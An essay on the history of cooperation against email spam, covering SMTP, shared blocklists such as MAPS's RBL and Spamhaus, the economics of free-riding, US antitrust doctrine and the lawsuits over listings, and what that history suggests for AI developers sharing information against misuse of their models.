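# What Anti-Spam Cooperation Teaches About Shared Defense Against AI Abuse

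## Why rival companies need one another against abuse

Spam is unsolicited bulk email, sent mostly to advertise something or to defraud the reader. Since the late 1990s the companies that carry email, many of them competitors, have worked together against it. They share lists of network addresses whose mail they may refuse, have agreed on common ways to check where a message comes from, and have pursued the hosts and payment accounts that spammers depend on. In 2025 the developers of large AI models began a similar effort, partly through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, against people who use AI systems for fraud, intrusion, harassment, deception or other harm. The email effort began about 25 years earlier and has produced measured results, serious mistakes and a fair amount of litigation. Its history can help show what rivals can achieve through voluntary cooperation, and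 where they needed a dominant firm, a court or a legislature to get further.

Spam is older than the cooperation against it. Ferrara (2019), in *The History of Digital Spam*, dates the first case to 1978, when Digital Equipment Corporation announced a new computer to over 400 subscribers of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1994 the law firm Canter & Siegel advertised its immigration services in more than six thousand online discussion groups at once. Both senders suffered for it, and Canter & Siegel went out of business. A small community with a shared code of conduct could police itself that way. The scale was different by 2015, when the Internet Society's *The Challenge of Spam* (2015) cited estimates of more than 100 billion spam messages a day, up to 85 percent of all email.

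### How email travels

Organizations exchange email using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which has changed little since engineers first specified it more than forty years ago. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025) sets out the current version, which the IETF, an internet standards body, has approved.

Suppose that Anna, whose address ends in a.example, writes to Ben at b.example. Her mail program sends the message to her provider's server. That server looks up b.example in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, and finds the machine that accepts mail for Ben's domain. It connects to that machine and uses separate commands to identify itself, give the address for error reports, and name the recipient. It then sends the message, including the "From" line that Ben will read. The receiving server answers each command with a numeric code. Once it has accepted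 the message, it must either deliver it or report the failure. If it is only a relay, it passes the message to the next machine by the same steps.

The computer sending an email supplies its own name, the return address and the "From" line, and SMTP gives the receiver no way to check that the sender is real or has permission to use the address. Klensin notes that even fairly casual users can connect directly to a receiving server and fool a naive reader about where a message came from. SMTP's designers wanted reliable transport, and the freedom to name another sender has honest uses, such as when an assistant writes on behalf of a manager or a company wants error reports to go to a special mailbox. Klensin calls most efforts to remove that freedom misguided. Instead, engineers later added separate checks, the SPF, DKIM and DMARC standards, which let a receiver test whether a message comes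 from the domain it names.

A sending machine's numeric network address is much harder to fake than the name or return address it gives. *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs* (Lindberg, 1999), a guide for makers of mail server software, assessed how far a receiver could trust each piece of information it gets during delivery. It described the sender's stated name and return address as "easily and often forged", the recipient's address as correct or at least intended, and the sender's network address as reliable. This is why the early shared blocklists were lists of network addresses.

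### Open relays

An open relay is a mail server that accepts messages from anyone, for anyone, and passes them on. Running one was an ordinary courtesy on the early internet, but it let spammers hand off the work of delivery and hide where their mail came from. SMTP encourages a sender to transmit a single copy of a message for many recipients, so a spammer could upload one copy with a long list of addresses and the relay would deliver it to all of them. Recipients then saw a connection from the relay rather than the spammer. If the relay was a university's mail server, for example, they could not block its address without also blocking mail from students and staff.

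The law was little help. Lindberg describes a sender in the United States using an innocent third party's relay in Sweden to reach recipients back in the United States. This was theft of service in most countries, but recovering damages across those borders was extremely difficult. As a technical remedy, he proposed that a server accept a message only if the recipient belongs to one of its own domains or the calling machine is one it has authorized. According to Klensin, most sites now restrict relaying in a similar way.

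Lindberg did not expect this to end spam. Even if 99 percent of servers adopted the rule on the first day, he warned, spammers would find the remaining 1 percent or connect directly to every recipient's server at a higher cost. He thought the rule was still worth adopting, because spammers who had to use their own machines would be exposed to filters and lawsuits. But the incentives were discouraging for anyone relying on good will, because the owner of a careless server lost some capacity and perhaps some reputation, while most of the damage fell on other companies' mailboxes.

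### Who pays for spam

In 1999, Lindberg calculated that a 10-kilobyte message sent to 10,000 mailboxes on the same host took up 100 megabytes. Forty such mailings filled a 4-gigabyte disk, which was then the state of the art. Many customers also paid by the minute to download the spam, while the sender paid almost nothing. Sixteen years later, the Internet Society made the same complaint that recipients, network operators and the owners of infected computers bear most of the cost.

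Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is roughly $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue. The true ratio of harm to profit was probably higher, because the comparison uses only American costs but worldwide revenue, and that revenue is before expenses. The cost estimate also counts the costs that remained after firms had invested heavily in filters.

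Those filters complicate the claim that no company can defend itself alone. Ferrara reports that detection at the large mail services was nearly perfect by 2019. He also suspects that much of the best work stays secret, mainly for three reasons: a good filter is a competitive advantage, publishing its methods helps spammers get around it, and established methods become more valuable once detection is so good that further refinement may not repay its cost. A large provider can therefore protect its own users rather well. But smaller providers can't afford that kind of research, and one company's filter doesn't stop the same spammer from reaching another company's customers.

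### A worked example of free-riding

Companies have an incentive to keep quiet about the attackers they find. Suppose ten firms have each discovered one attacker. Reporting an attacker costs a firm 2 units in staff time and legal review. Each report is worth 1 unit to every other firm, which can now block that attacker in advance. The reporting firm gains nothing from its own report because it has already blocked the attacker.

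If all ten firms report, each receives nine useful reports and loses 2 by reporting, for a net gain of 7. If one firm stays silent while the other nine report, it gets 9 and the others get 6 each. If only one firm reports, it gets −2, when it would have had 0 by staying silent. A firm is therefore better off by 2 if it stays silent, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, each ends up with 0 instead of 7, a problem economists call free-riding.

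Firms have more reason to report abuse when they deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose they face the same choice every month, and all stop reporting for good once they catch one of them keeping silent. A silent firm collects 9 this month and nothing afterwards, while a firm that keeps reporting collects 7 every month the arrangement lasts. If p is the chance that the arrangement lasts another month, steady reporting is worth 7/(1 − p) in total, which exceeds 9 whenever p is above 2/9, or about 22 percent. That threshold is low, but the argument assumes that the other firms notice silence. A firm that reports nothing may simply have found nothing, and if the others can't tell the difference, the threat to stop reporting won't deter firms from withholding what they find. General silence is also stable, because no firm gains by reporting first when it expects no reports from the others.

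A membership rule, under which only firms that report may receive reports, is more direct. Staying silent then yields 0, while membership yields up to 7. The difficulty is getting started. A firm that joins one existing member gains 1 from the exchange but gives up 2 by reporting. It breaks even with two partners and comes out ahead only with three or more, so somebody has to absorb the early losses or bring in several firms at once. The rule also works only if members can withhold the information from outsiders, so it can't be used with a public list. It invites token contributions too, because a worthless report earns the same access as a good one.

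Suppose one of the ten firms is very large. Attackers who break into accounts at the smaller firms use them against the large firm's customers, so every report it sends out saves it 3. Since it spends only 2 on each report, it will report whatever the others do, and the other nine benefit even if they don't report. It can also refuse to deal with firms that don't report. If a small firm would lose 5 by being cut off, it does better to spend 2 on reporting, so all nine comply. The outcome is good for everyone in the example, although the large firm has set the rules.

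This calculation omits the harm from mistaken reports. A report that wrongly names a legitimate customer makes nine other firms turn away business, and it may ruin the customer.

### What a mail receiver and an AI developer can see

Spam is a kind of message, whereas AI abuse is defined by the tool used. The two overlap, and Ferrara was already writing about "AI spam" in 2019, but a break-in planned with a chatbot's help may involve no spam. The companies that could notice the abuse also hold different evidence.

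A fraudster might open an account with an AI developer, pay with a stolen card and ask for forty versions of an overdue-invoice reminder in the name of a building supplier, then email them to several thousand businesses from a rented server. The developer can see the account, payment, prompts and outputs before any victim receives a message. It can't see whether the messages were sent or whether anyone paid. The request alone doesn't prove fraud either, since invoice reminders are ordinary office work.

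A company that receives the mail sees the address of the rented server, the finished text, how many of its users got a copy and how many marked it as spam. Several thousand near-identical invoices sent to strangers look suspicious even without other context. But the receiver doesn't know who rented the server, how they paid for their tools or whether an AI system wrote the text.

Mail companies also have the advantage of connected systems. The same spammer tends to turn up at many of them, so each can check a rival's report against its own logs. AI developers don't pass their customers' traffic to one another, so someone banned by one developer can join another as a new customer with a clean record. A warning is therefore more valuable among AI developers than among mail companies, but it is also harder to verify, because the second developer may have nothing to check it against. The evidence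 is also more sensitive, since a prompt can contain a customer's private or confidential text, while a server's network address does not. When someone runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, on their own computer, the developer sees none of that activity.

### The two antitrust questions

Under antitrust law, competitors are expected to make their decisions separately. Companies that cooperate against abuse may end up refusing the same customers and sharing business information with one another, and a separate doctrine covers each.

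A group boycott is an agreement among firms not to deal with another firm. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guidance that any company may refuse business on its own, but that an agreement among competitors to do so may be illegal, especially if together they have market power. Email operators have long refused mail on their own in this way. Klensin calls it well established that a server may refuse mail for any operational or technical reason that makes sense to its owner, though he adds that excessive refusals would threaten the reach of email as a whole. The FTC's own cases involve cruder conduct, such as that of a group of California car dealers who boycotted a newspaper to stop it from telling readers how to use wholesale prices when shopping for a car.

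Keeping out fraudsters is a good reason for rivals to cooperate, but their cooperation can still harm competition. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A shared list becomes awkward when it names a competitor of the firms that run it.

The other concern is sharing commercially sensitive information. A firm that knows its rival's next price has less need to compete on price. In a 2014 post, the FTC described prices, costs, output, customers and strategic plans as risky to share, and treated current, company-specific data as riskier than old or pooled data. It considered technical information about cyber threats unlikely to cause trouble. That category clearly covers an attacker's network address, but a developer's file on a customer it banned last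 week is a harder case because it is recent, specific and about a customer.

In the nearest precedent in the post, money-transfer companies wanted to share a database of agents they had dropped for breaking the law or company policy. FTC staff said they had no intention of challenging it, though this was staff advice, not a court ruling. *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a paper from BIAC, the business lobby at the OECD, also treats sharing fraud data as legitimate if firms structure the exchange properly.

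The FTC post also described a "safety zone" of exchanges that the agencies would generally not challenge. A third party had to manage the data, which had to be more than three months old, and each published statistic had to combine data from at least five firms so that nobody could identify any one of them. Those terms suit an industry salary survey, but they are useless for stopping an attacker, whose address may change within hours and whom a pooled statistic could never identify. The FTC and the Justice Department have since withdrawn the guidelines on which the post relied, and in February 2026 they began asking the public what new ones should contain.

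## The first shared blocklist and the lawsuits against it

The first widely shared blocklist raised antitrust worries within months of its creation. In 1997 Paul Vixie and Dave Rand, two internet software engineers, started a list of network addresses that had sent them spam, and other network managers soon wanted to use it. That September one manager proposed that Vixie email out each update so that operators could review new entries before blocking them. Vixie (1997) rejected the idea in *BGP blackholing spam*. He had already received a legal threat and had "very real worries" about "conspiracy in restraint of trade", a phrase from US antitrust law. He would share the list only through a live feed, which let him withdraw an entry immediately without anyone else's help.

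The feed went to routers, the machines that direct internet traffic, and a router that used it blocked all traffic from a listed address, not just mail. On October 3, 1997, Eric Ziegast, who worked for Vixie's company, built a version that blocked only email. Vixie (2008) recalled in *History Question* that Ziegast disliked rejecting all traffic when rejecting mail would do, so he converted the list into domain name system entries and wrote four lines of mail server rules to look them up. Levine (2010) reports in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* that this version quickly became more popular than the router feed, and that others copied the method for their own lists.

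Vixie and Rand ran the list through a nonprofit company in California, the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), and called it the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL). By the summer of 2000 it included about 3,200 alleged spammers, according to Chief Marketer's *cease fire*, and an estimated 20,000 internet providers, companies, government agencies and individuals consulted it. MAPS had 16 paid staff and about 24 volunteers. Lookups were free because the founders and some paid consulting work covered the costs. That solved the problem of getting started, since users could benefit from the list without having to report anything.

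### How a lookup works

Suppose a machine at the network address 192.0.2.99 connects to Ben's provider to deliver a message, and the provider uses a blocklist published under the domain bad.example.com. The provider's server takes the machine's address from the connection, reverses the order of its four numbers and adds the list's domain, which gives 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. It then looks up that name in the domain name system, as it would look up a website. The server reverses the numbers because a domain name starts with its most specific part, while a network address ends with it. The reversal also lets the list's operator cover a block of 256 neighboring addresses with a single entry.

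If the address isn't on the list, the lookup finds no such name. If it is, the lookup normally returns 127.0.0.2, a code for "listed" in the form of a network address. Addresses that begin with 127 point back to the computer that uses them, so a program that treats the code as a real address won't send traffic to another computer. Levine also describes lists with several categories. If a final 2 stands for open relays and a final 4 for infected machines, the lookup for an address in both returns 127.0.0.6. The operator can attach a line of text giving the reason for the entry.

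Ben's provider then decides whether to refuse the connection and send the reason back to the caller, count the listing as one factor in a spam score, or accept the mail anyway.

This last step was the core of MAPS's legal position, because MAPS never handled the mail. Al Iverson, who had worked there, explained in Spam Resource's *ramblings about maps and rbl* (2001) that MAPS couldn't step in between two sites and "has to be invited to assist" in refusing traffic. On this view, MAPS published an opinion about a sender, and each provider used its own property as it liked. Senders had to show why MAPS should answer for other people's decisions, or, if they sued a provider, overcome the long-accepted freedom of a mail server's owner to refuse mail. Their lawyers therefore challenged the opinion as defamation or as interference with the senders' contracts, or challenged the combined effect of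 many refusals under antitrust law.

In practice, providers chose less deliberately than this suggests. A provider set up its server once, and from then on the server applied whatever entries MAPS added. Levine warns that a manager who uses a blocklist is "entrusting part of his or her server management" to its operator. Some operators have closed their lists by listing every address on the internet, which made any server still using the list refuse all mail. Most providers probably thought about individual entries only when customers complained. Tamplin, in *Stealth Blocking*, recalled that his former employer, an internet provider, used the RBL until MAPS listed Netcom, another provider. Customers complained, and the company dropped the list until it could let each customer turn it on or off.

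Networks that still used the router feed could do more damage. In December 2000, Slashdot's *MAPS RBL Is Now Censorware* named websites that people could not reach through the network company AboveNet or other providers that used the list. The sites, including one belonging to the town of Cary, North Carolina, shared a block of addresses that MAPS had listed.

The RBL was not an especially good spam filter. The journalist Declan McCullagh had recommended it in 2000 but withdrew the recommendation after looking into spam statistics. McCullagh (2001), in *Federal judge denies order against Realtime Blackhole List*, called MAPS's list of open relays far more effective because a partly automatic system updated it faster. The RBL was slower because people investigated complaints and negotiated with senders before listing them. That process was of little use against spammers who changed addresses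 every week, but it gave MAPS leverage over established companies with permanent servers, which were also the companies that could afford to sue.

### The demand for confirmed opt-in

MAPS used that leverage to press marketing companies for confirmed opt-in, also called verified or double opt-in. A person enters an email address on a website, the company sends a message to that address, and the company adds it to the mailing list only if the owner replies. With ordinary opt-in, a prankster can sign up somebody else, and a company can claim consent that nobody gave. Vixie told Chief Marketer that unverified opt-in was so open to abuse that the industry could not continue with it.

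The marketers' objection was mainly commercial. Yesmail, a Chicago company with a database of about 12 million email accounts, already used double opt-in for some clients, but an executive told Computerworld (2000) that changing the whole business model overnight to satisfy MAPS would be "ludicrous". Exactis, which delivered bulk email for other companies, feared that its clients would leave for competitors with looser rules. That fear was reasonable, because a company that adopted double opt-in alone would shorten its own lists for the sake of a cleaner mail system while its rivals kept their longer ones. A blocklist could remove this disadvantage by imposing the same rule on everyone, but that also made it look like private regulation of the industry.

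Yesmail sued first, on July 13, 2000, before MAPS had listed it. A federal judge in Chicago issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that barred MAPS from adding Yesmail to the list until the court could hear both sides. Chief Marketer's *Yesmail Gets Restraining Order Against MAPS Blacklist* dates the order to the day of the complaint, while Computerworld dates it to July 18. The two sides suspended the case on July 25 and later lifted the order by mutual consent.

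Both sides could claim to have won. Vixie said that Yesmail's policies, on closer inspection, made it ineligible for the list. Chief Marketer read the truce as a concession by MAPS that it couldn't insist on double opt-in. But InternetNews' *24/7, MAPS Clash over Exactis Lawsuit* later reported that the case had ended in August with Yesmail agreeing to use only fully verified lists. The truce came while the two sides were still negotiating, so both reports may have been accurate when published.

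### Harris Interactive

Harris Interactive, a market research company in Rochester, New York, surveyed a panel of about 6.6 million people by email. In July 2000 MAPS put Harris on its blocklist, and Harris lost contact with about 2.7 million panel members. At the end of the month Harris sued MAPS, America Online (AOL), Microsoft, Qwest and other internet providers for at least $50 million. IT World Canada's *Research firm sues AOL and Microsoft over spam accusation* reported Harris's complaint that MAPS gave accused companies no process for presenting their side and no impartial review of the decision.

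Harris also objected to who had accused it. Martin Roth, the president of another market research company, Incon Research, had nominated Harris for the list. MAPS then assigned Roth, one of its volunteers, to investigate the alleged spamming, which MAPS project manager Kelly Thompson confirmed in Chief Marketer's *Split Decision*. Thompson said the two companies worked in the same field but she wouldn't necessarily call them direct competitors. A systems administrator in Russia had complained earlier, which led to a brief listing in December 1999, and Nick Nicholas, then on MAPS's staff, made a third complaint. Harris said it had records of where and when every panelist signed up. Even if all three complaints were true, MAPS had let an accuser with a possible business interest investigate his own accusation.

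On August 8 the judge refused Harris a restraining order. Thompson told Schonwald (2000), in *MAPS Wins First-Round in Spam Case*, that the judge had found the claim of irreparable harm weaker than Harris had suggested. Harris then got most of what it wanted from the providers. It dropped AOL from the suit the same day, saying it could now reach its panelists there. In September Microsoft agreed to let Harris's mail through to Hotmail, and neither company paid the other, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft, Harris Interactive Reach Anti-Spam Settlement* (2000). Harris ended the whole case on September 11. By then it could reach 98.3 percent of its panel, an executive told Naraine (2000) in *Jabs Traded, Slugfest Ends*, although MAPS still listed it.

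Harris stayed on the blocklist for almost another year. MAPS removed it in August 2001 in return for a promise to adopt confirmed opt-in for new and existing panelists. According to InternetNews' *MAPS, Harris Interactive Put Aside Differences* (2001), the promise exempted anyone who had already completed a survey. Harris had also come to see some merit in confirmed opt-in, and said that confirmed panelists gave more thorough answers.

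MAPS could put a company on the list, but a couple of large providers among the RBL's 20,000 users determined how much the listing hurt Harris. It had cut the company off from about 41 percent of its panel. Once mail reached AOL and Hotmail again, the figure fell to under 2 percent, or roughly 110,000 people.

Sources conflict on whether AOL used the RBL. An AOL spokesman told IT World Canada that neither AOL nor any of its internet brands did, and Chief Marketer described AOL as a non-subscriber. But Naraine wrote that AOL had announced it had "ditched" the MAPS software, and InternetNews still counted AOL among the list's former users in 2001. Schonwald (2000), in *Harris Drops Lawsuit Against AOL in "Spam Case"*, reported that Harris first announced that AOL had agreed to restore its mail, then issued a correction saying that it had not dropped AOL from the lawsuit because of any such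 agreement. AOL's denial is the most direct evidence, though it came from a defendant. AOL had its own filters and could have blocked Harris without consulting MAPS. If it did, the RBL did not cause a large part of the damage, since 1.3 million of Harris's panelists had AOL addresses.

### Exactis and Media3

The dispute with Exactis began with complaints in April 2000. According to MAPS, Exactis agreed that spring to introduce confirmed opt-in for its own lists and those of its clients, then backed out. In mid-November MAPS listed about 150 of Exactis's mail servers. Exactis sued in Denver, arguing that its clients, not Exactis, decided who should receive their messages. This was a weak defense against a receiver's complaint, because a company that leaves consent to its clients can't know whether every client obtained it.

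Exactis nevertheless won a restraining order. On November 17 the judge ordered MAPS to take the servers off the list and to withdraw any comments to providers suggesting that the company sent spam. InternetNews' *24/7 Media Snags Restraining Order Against MAPS* (2000) reported testimony by a MAPS official that fewer than a dozen complaints had named Exactis in a year when it sent more than four billion emails. That was weak evidence for refusing mail from 150 servers, although the low count doesn't prove that the mail was welcome, since few recipients would have known to complain to MAPS. Exactis later won an injunction as well. The parties settled in October 2001, when Experian owned Exactis, and the settlement did not require Exactis to verify its lists.

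Media3, a web hosting company in Massachusetts, fared worse in court. MAPS listed the company in June 2000, and Media3 sued in December. In January 2001 the judge refused to order its removal, partly because Media3 hadn't shown that staying on the list would do it irreparable harm. McCullagh reported that the judge also doubted that the label "spam-friendly" was defamatory, because the statement "appears to be accurate". Media3 still got off the list that August through a settlement with confidential terms, according to InternetNews' *MAPS, Media3 Settle Mail-Blocking Case* (2001).

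### Was the blocklist a group boycott?

David Post, a law professor who defended the RBL, described MAPS in *Of Black Holes and Decentralized Law Making in Cyberspace* as coordinating "a kind of group boycott" by internet providers. Vixie had also seen the antitrust risk. When an angry sender threatened to sue users of the list, Vixie (1998) wrote in *Lawsuit threat against RBL users* that there seemed to be no grounds for an ordinary civil suit, but that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, was "more applicable". In the same discussion, Denninger (1998) warned that many small networks could gain market power by making the same decision jointly.

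The hard question is whether the providers acted jointly. The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies to agreements, and companies don't make an agreement just by reaching the same decision separately. One useful test is whether a provider would have refused the mail even if no other provider did. It would refuse ordinary spam whatever its rivals did, because blocking saves disk space and spares its customers annoyance. In contrast, the California car dealers' boycott of a newspaper made sense only as a joint effort, because a single dealer who withdrew his advertisements would have lost customers and changed nothing.

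By this test, much of the RBL was parallel independent choice, but some of it was not. According to the Berkman Center's *Barbed Wire on the Electronic Frontier*, a student's notes of a 1999 Harvard class, Vixie told the class that MAPS also listed people who sold spamming software, even if they had never sent any spam. Refusing mail from such a seller doesn't give a provider cleaner mailboxes. The provider benefits only if enough networks refuse together to put the seller out of business, as in a boycott. Herbert (1998) drew a similar line in the discussion of the threatened lawsuit. He thought it fair to list the server of a website that spam had advertised, but wrote that listing the same company's unrelated websites at other providers might approach an illegal blacklist. He knew of no case where MAPS had done so.

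Confirmed opt-in falls in between. Any provider might want senders to verify their lists, but refusing Harris's surveys also meant withholding mail that many of its own customers had asked for. The strongest evidence that the providers acted independently is that Hotmail then looked into Harris, disagreed with MAPS and delivered the mail while the listing stood. If the providers had promised one another to honor the list, Hotmail would have been breaking that promise, and nobody seems to have accused it of doing so.

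A plaintiff could still have argued that each provider joined a common plan by subscribing, because it knew that the list's effect depended on how many subscribers it had. Even then, the plan would not have been automatically illegal, because courts condemn only some boycotts outright, as Bona explains in *Group Boycotts Under US Antitrust Law*. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the reasons for the arrangement. Flaim applied this rule to a later scheme, the Copyright Alert System, through which internet providers acted jointly against online copyright infringement, and found significant anticompetitive concerns. MAPS would have had a good justification, since spam did real damage. But it would also have had to defend its procedures, and Roth's double role would have been hard to explain.

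Harris's case was more serious than the others because it involved competitors, and the listing might have cut a rival off from its customers. Harris said that AOL owned a competing market research company and had blocked Harris's mail to give that company an advantage. That would have given AOL a motive, but a motive doesn't prove an agreement, and the reports of the dispute don't connect AOL to the decision to list Harris. Roth helped bring about the listing, but he had no large mail service to enforce it. Harris would have needed to show that somebody with a competing business had used the list to get others to refuse its mail, and it dropped the suit before any court examined the question. If AOL blocked Harris on its own, AOL wasn't part of a boycott, and Harris would have had to rely on the much narrower rules against a single dominant company.

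Post's defense of MAPS depended on competition. He told the Harvard class that people could choose their provider and providers could choose their list, so subscribing was voluntary and MAPS was answerable to its users. MIT's network manager objected that many customers had only one broadband provider and had to accept whatever list it used. Post conceded that he would worry if there were only one list, or if Microsoft built one into its software. But Vixie was trying to bring other lists under MAPS and expected the market to consolidate. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 later created an antitrust exemption for sharing information on cyber threats, but MAPS had no such protection.

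### The search for a precedent

MAPS wanted these lawsuits. Its website had a page on how to sue it, and Vixie wrote in 1998 that he would like to create some case law because Congress was "being gutless". After Harris sued, Thompson told InternetNews, in *Anti-Spam Organization Vows to Fight Lawsuit*, that MAPS hoped to establish that its servers were private property and that it could decide what they carried. During the Exactis dispute, Anne Mitchell, MAPS's director of legal and public affairs, said that the ultimate answer to spam was law, and that one way to get it was to have courts uphold what MAPS was doing. This made some sense, because the United States had no federal spam statute at the time and a clear ruling would have protected every network that used a blocklist, including small ones that could not afford to defend themselves.

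Iverson thought the strategy had failed. He wrote on Spam Resource after the Exactis settlement that he still supported a network owner's right to block anyone but had lost faith in MAPS. It had invited lawsuits to set precedents, but its opponents had better lawyers and more money, and the cases ended in "unsatisfactory, imperfect outcomes". He considered Exactis the perfect test case and the settlement a loss, because any company that MAPS asked to verify its list could now point out that Experian didn't have to. He also doubted that MAPS had the money to survive much longer.

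The results largely support Iverson. Judges granted emergency orders to Yesmail and Exactis and refused them to Harris and Media3, and all four disputes ended in private agreements that bound nobody else. The Media3 ruling came closest to setting a precedent, but it was preliminary, and the passage McCullagh quotes concerns defamation, not whether thousands of networks may follow one list. But Iverson was probably too confident about Exactis. MAPS would have gone to trial before a court that had already ruled against it, with fewer than a dozen complaints as evidence. A defeat would have given every later plaintiff a decision to cite.

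Other blocklist and reporting services faced the same question. The bulk mailer OptInRealBig sued SpamCop, a service that passes spam complaints to internet providers. A judge refused an injunction because OptInRealBig had not shown that SpamCop acted with malice or did anything wrongful in sending the reports, according to ClickZ's *OptInRealBig Denied Injunction in Case Against SpamCop*. The later case e360 v. Spamhaus reached a judgment.

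## Spamhaus and the cost of false listings

Steve Linford founded the Spamhaus Project, the nonprofit that e360 sued, in London in 1998. Spamhaus says it launched its main list, the Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL), in 2001. In November 2026 it said its data protected 4.5 billion mailboxes, though many people have more than one. Some very large companies use the lists. In July 2018, for example, a reader sent Word to the Wise, a blog about email delivery, a notice from Microsoft refusing a message because the sender's address was on a Spamhaus list. A mistake by Spamhaus can therefore cut a sender off from a large part of the world's email at once.

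### Getting on the lists, and off them

Investigators compile the SBL by hand. It usually has 30,000 to 40,000 entries, each covering a single address or a range. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* gives many grounds for listing besides sending spam, including hosting a website that spam advertises, running a fake bank login page, controlling infected computers and selling software for spammers. Spamhaus judges a message by whether the recipients consented to it, not by its content. Its *General Definitions* calls it "entirely irrelevant" whether unsolicited bulk mail complies with the US spam statute, so a company can obey the law and still be listed.

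When Spamhaus researchers add an entry, they email the network or hosting company responsible for the address. Only that company can request removal, so a listed business must first persuade its provider that it has fixed the problem. Spamhaus charges nothing for removal and warns that anyone who offers it for a fee is running a scam. Spamhaus alone decides whether to remove an entry, and no outside body hears appeals. Harris Interactive complained in 2000 that MAPS also had no outside appeal. Successful requests take effect quickly because Spamhaus rebuilds the list every five minutes.

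Software maintains a second list, Combined Spam Sources (CSS). It adds an address after several suspicious events, and the entry normally expires three days after the last one. The owner can also remove the address without answering any questions, but only a limited number of times, and the software will list it again if the problem continues. Spamhaus doesn't provide samples of the spam behind a CSS entry. Samples could help a spammer work out which mailboxes caught him, but without them an innocent owner has to search through server logs for an unexplained fault. The Policy Blocklist (PBL) covers ranges, such as home connections, that shouldn't send mail directly to other companies' servers, so a listing there isn't an accusation. Somebody who runs a proper mail server on a fixed address in one of these ranges can exclude that address, and Spamhaus says the change takes about 15 minutes.

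A false CSS entry often goes away on its own, while a false SBL entry can last until the provider asks for removal and Spamhaus agrees.

Spamhaus also knowingly lists some innocent senders. If a network ignores notices, or claims to have removed a spammer who keeps coming back, Spamhaus may extend the listing to the network's own machines, to neighboring ranges or to the whole network. It says this protects its users from a hazardous network. But customers who have sent no spam have their mail blocked too, and their complaints put pressure on the network. In slides for a meeting of network operators, Spamhaus (2024) called such escalation a last resort and said there were very few cases. An accuracy study can't settle whether these listings are justified, because they aren't detection errors.

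### From $11.7 million to three dollars

e360 Insight was an email marketing company near Chicago, run by David Linhardt, that sent more than 6.6 billion messages in five years. Spamhaus put it on the Register of Known Spam Operations (ROKSO), which names people and businesses that at least three internet providers have thrown off for breaking their rules. Judge Ripple (2007), in *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project*, dates the listing to December 2003, though the trial judge later wrote that Spamhaus began listing e360 in 2006. e360 said that no provider had ever expelled it. It sued in Illinois for defamation and for interference with its existing contracts and future business.

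Spamhaus had the case moved to federal court and in July 2006 filed an answer with fourteen defenses, including that the court had no jurisdiction over a British organization. A month later its lawyer told the judge, Charles Kocoras, that Spamhaus wanted to withdraw the answer and take no further part in the case. "Do they want to lose?" Kocoras asked. He warned that defeat was now certain and entered a default, a finding against a party that doesn't defend itself. On September 13 he awarded e360 $11,715,000, the full amount Linhardt had claimed in a sworn statement. He also issued an injunction that barred Spamhaus from listing e360 unless it could show by "clear and convincing evidence" that e360 had broken US law. Spamhaus also had to post a notice on its website saying that e360 was not a spammer.

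Spamhaus replied that the order meant nothing in Britain and that it was still listing e360 "as usual", according to BetaNews' *Spamhaus Won't Pay Alleged Spammer* (2006). e360 then asked the judge to hold Spamhaus in contempt. Princeton CITP's *Spamhaus Tests U.S. Control Over Internet* (2006) reported that the court might take away Spamhaus's domain name, spamhaus.org. Losing the name would have done far more damage than the unpaid judgment, because mail servers use it to look up listings, and every lookup would have failed. Judge Kocoras (2006) denied the contempt motion on October 19 in *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project*, but left e360 free to try again.

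In August 2007 the appeals court upheld the default because Spamhaus had raised its objection to jurisdiction and then deliberately abandoned it. But the court threw out the damages, because Linhardt had given totals without evidence that the profits were ever likely, and the injunction, because it was too broad. The default established only that Spamhaus had wrongly called e360 a spammer by Spamhaus's own criteria. The judge could not use it to replace those criteria with a test based on US law, or to give e360 what Ripple called "a free pass for all time". If Spamhaus found new evidence, it could list the company again, and e360 would have to bring a new case.

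John Levine, who had written about how blocklists work, considered this an almost complete victory for Spamhaus. In CircleID's *Spamhaus Appeal*, he guessed that a lawyer had wrongly advised Spamhaus to withdraw and rely on English courts to refuse enforcement. Levine did not mention that Spamhaus could not go back to its original grounds for the ROKSO entry, but a reader, John Glube, pointed this out.

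e360 now had to prove its losses, and its claim kept changing. It rose from $11.7 million to $135 million before the trial, stood at $122 million when the trial opened and fell to $30 million in closing argument. Kocoras (2010), in *Memorandum Opinion*, found that the company had made less than $332,000 in profit in its entire existence. He also took apart the original figure. Linhardt had valued each of 45 million email addresses at 25 cents, which came to $11.25 million, and subtracted the $2 million he thought the company was worth after the listing. The difference, $9.25 million, made up most of the award. But the 25 cents was another company's asking price for a database it owned, with no evidence that anyone had paid it, and e360 only rented most of its addresses.

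To count blocked mail, Linhardt assumed that if a mail company had once returned an error message mentioning Spamhaus, it had blocked everything from e360 that year. But his own records showed that in 2006, users at 19 of the 100 mail domains he had identified as blocking e360 had opened its messages and clicked on links. Those 19 domains held 42 million of e360's 71 million active addresses. The listing evidently didn't shut e360 out of every network that used the list, or didn't do so all year.

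Kocoras accepted one of e360's claimed losses. Three customers, who together paid e360 $27,000 a month, had left because of the listing. He thought they would otherwise have stayed another month, so he awarded $27,000, plus a token dollar for each of the other two claims. Both sides appealed. In September 2011 Judge Hamilton (2011), in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, cut the award to $3, because the $27,000 was revenue and e360 had offered no evidence of how much would have been profit.

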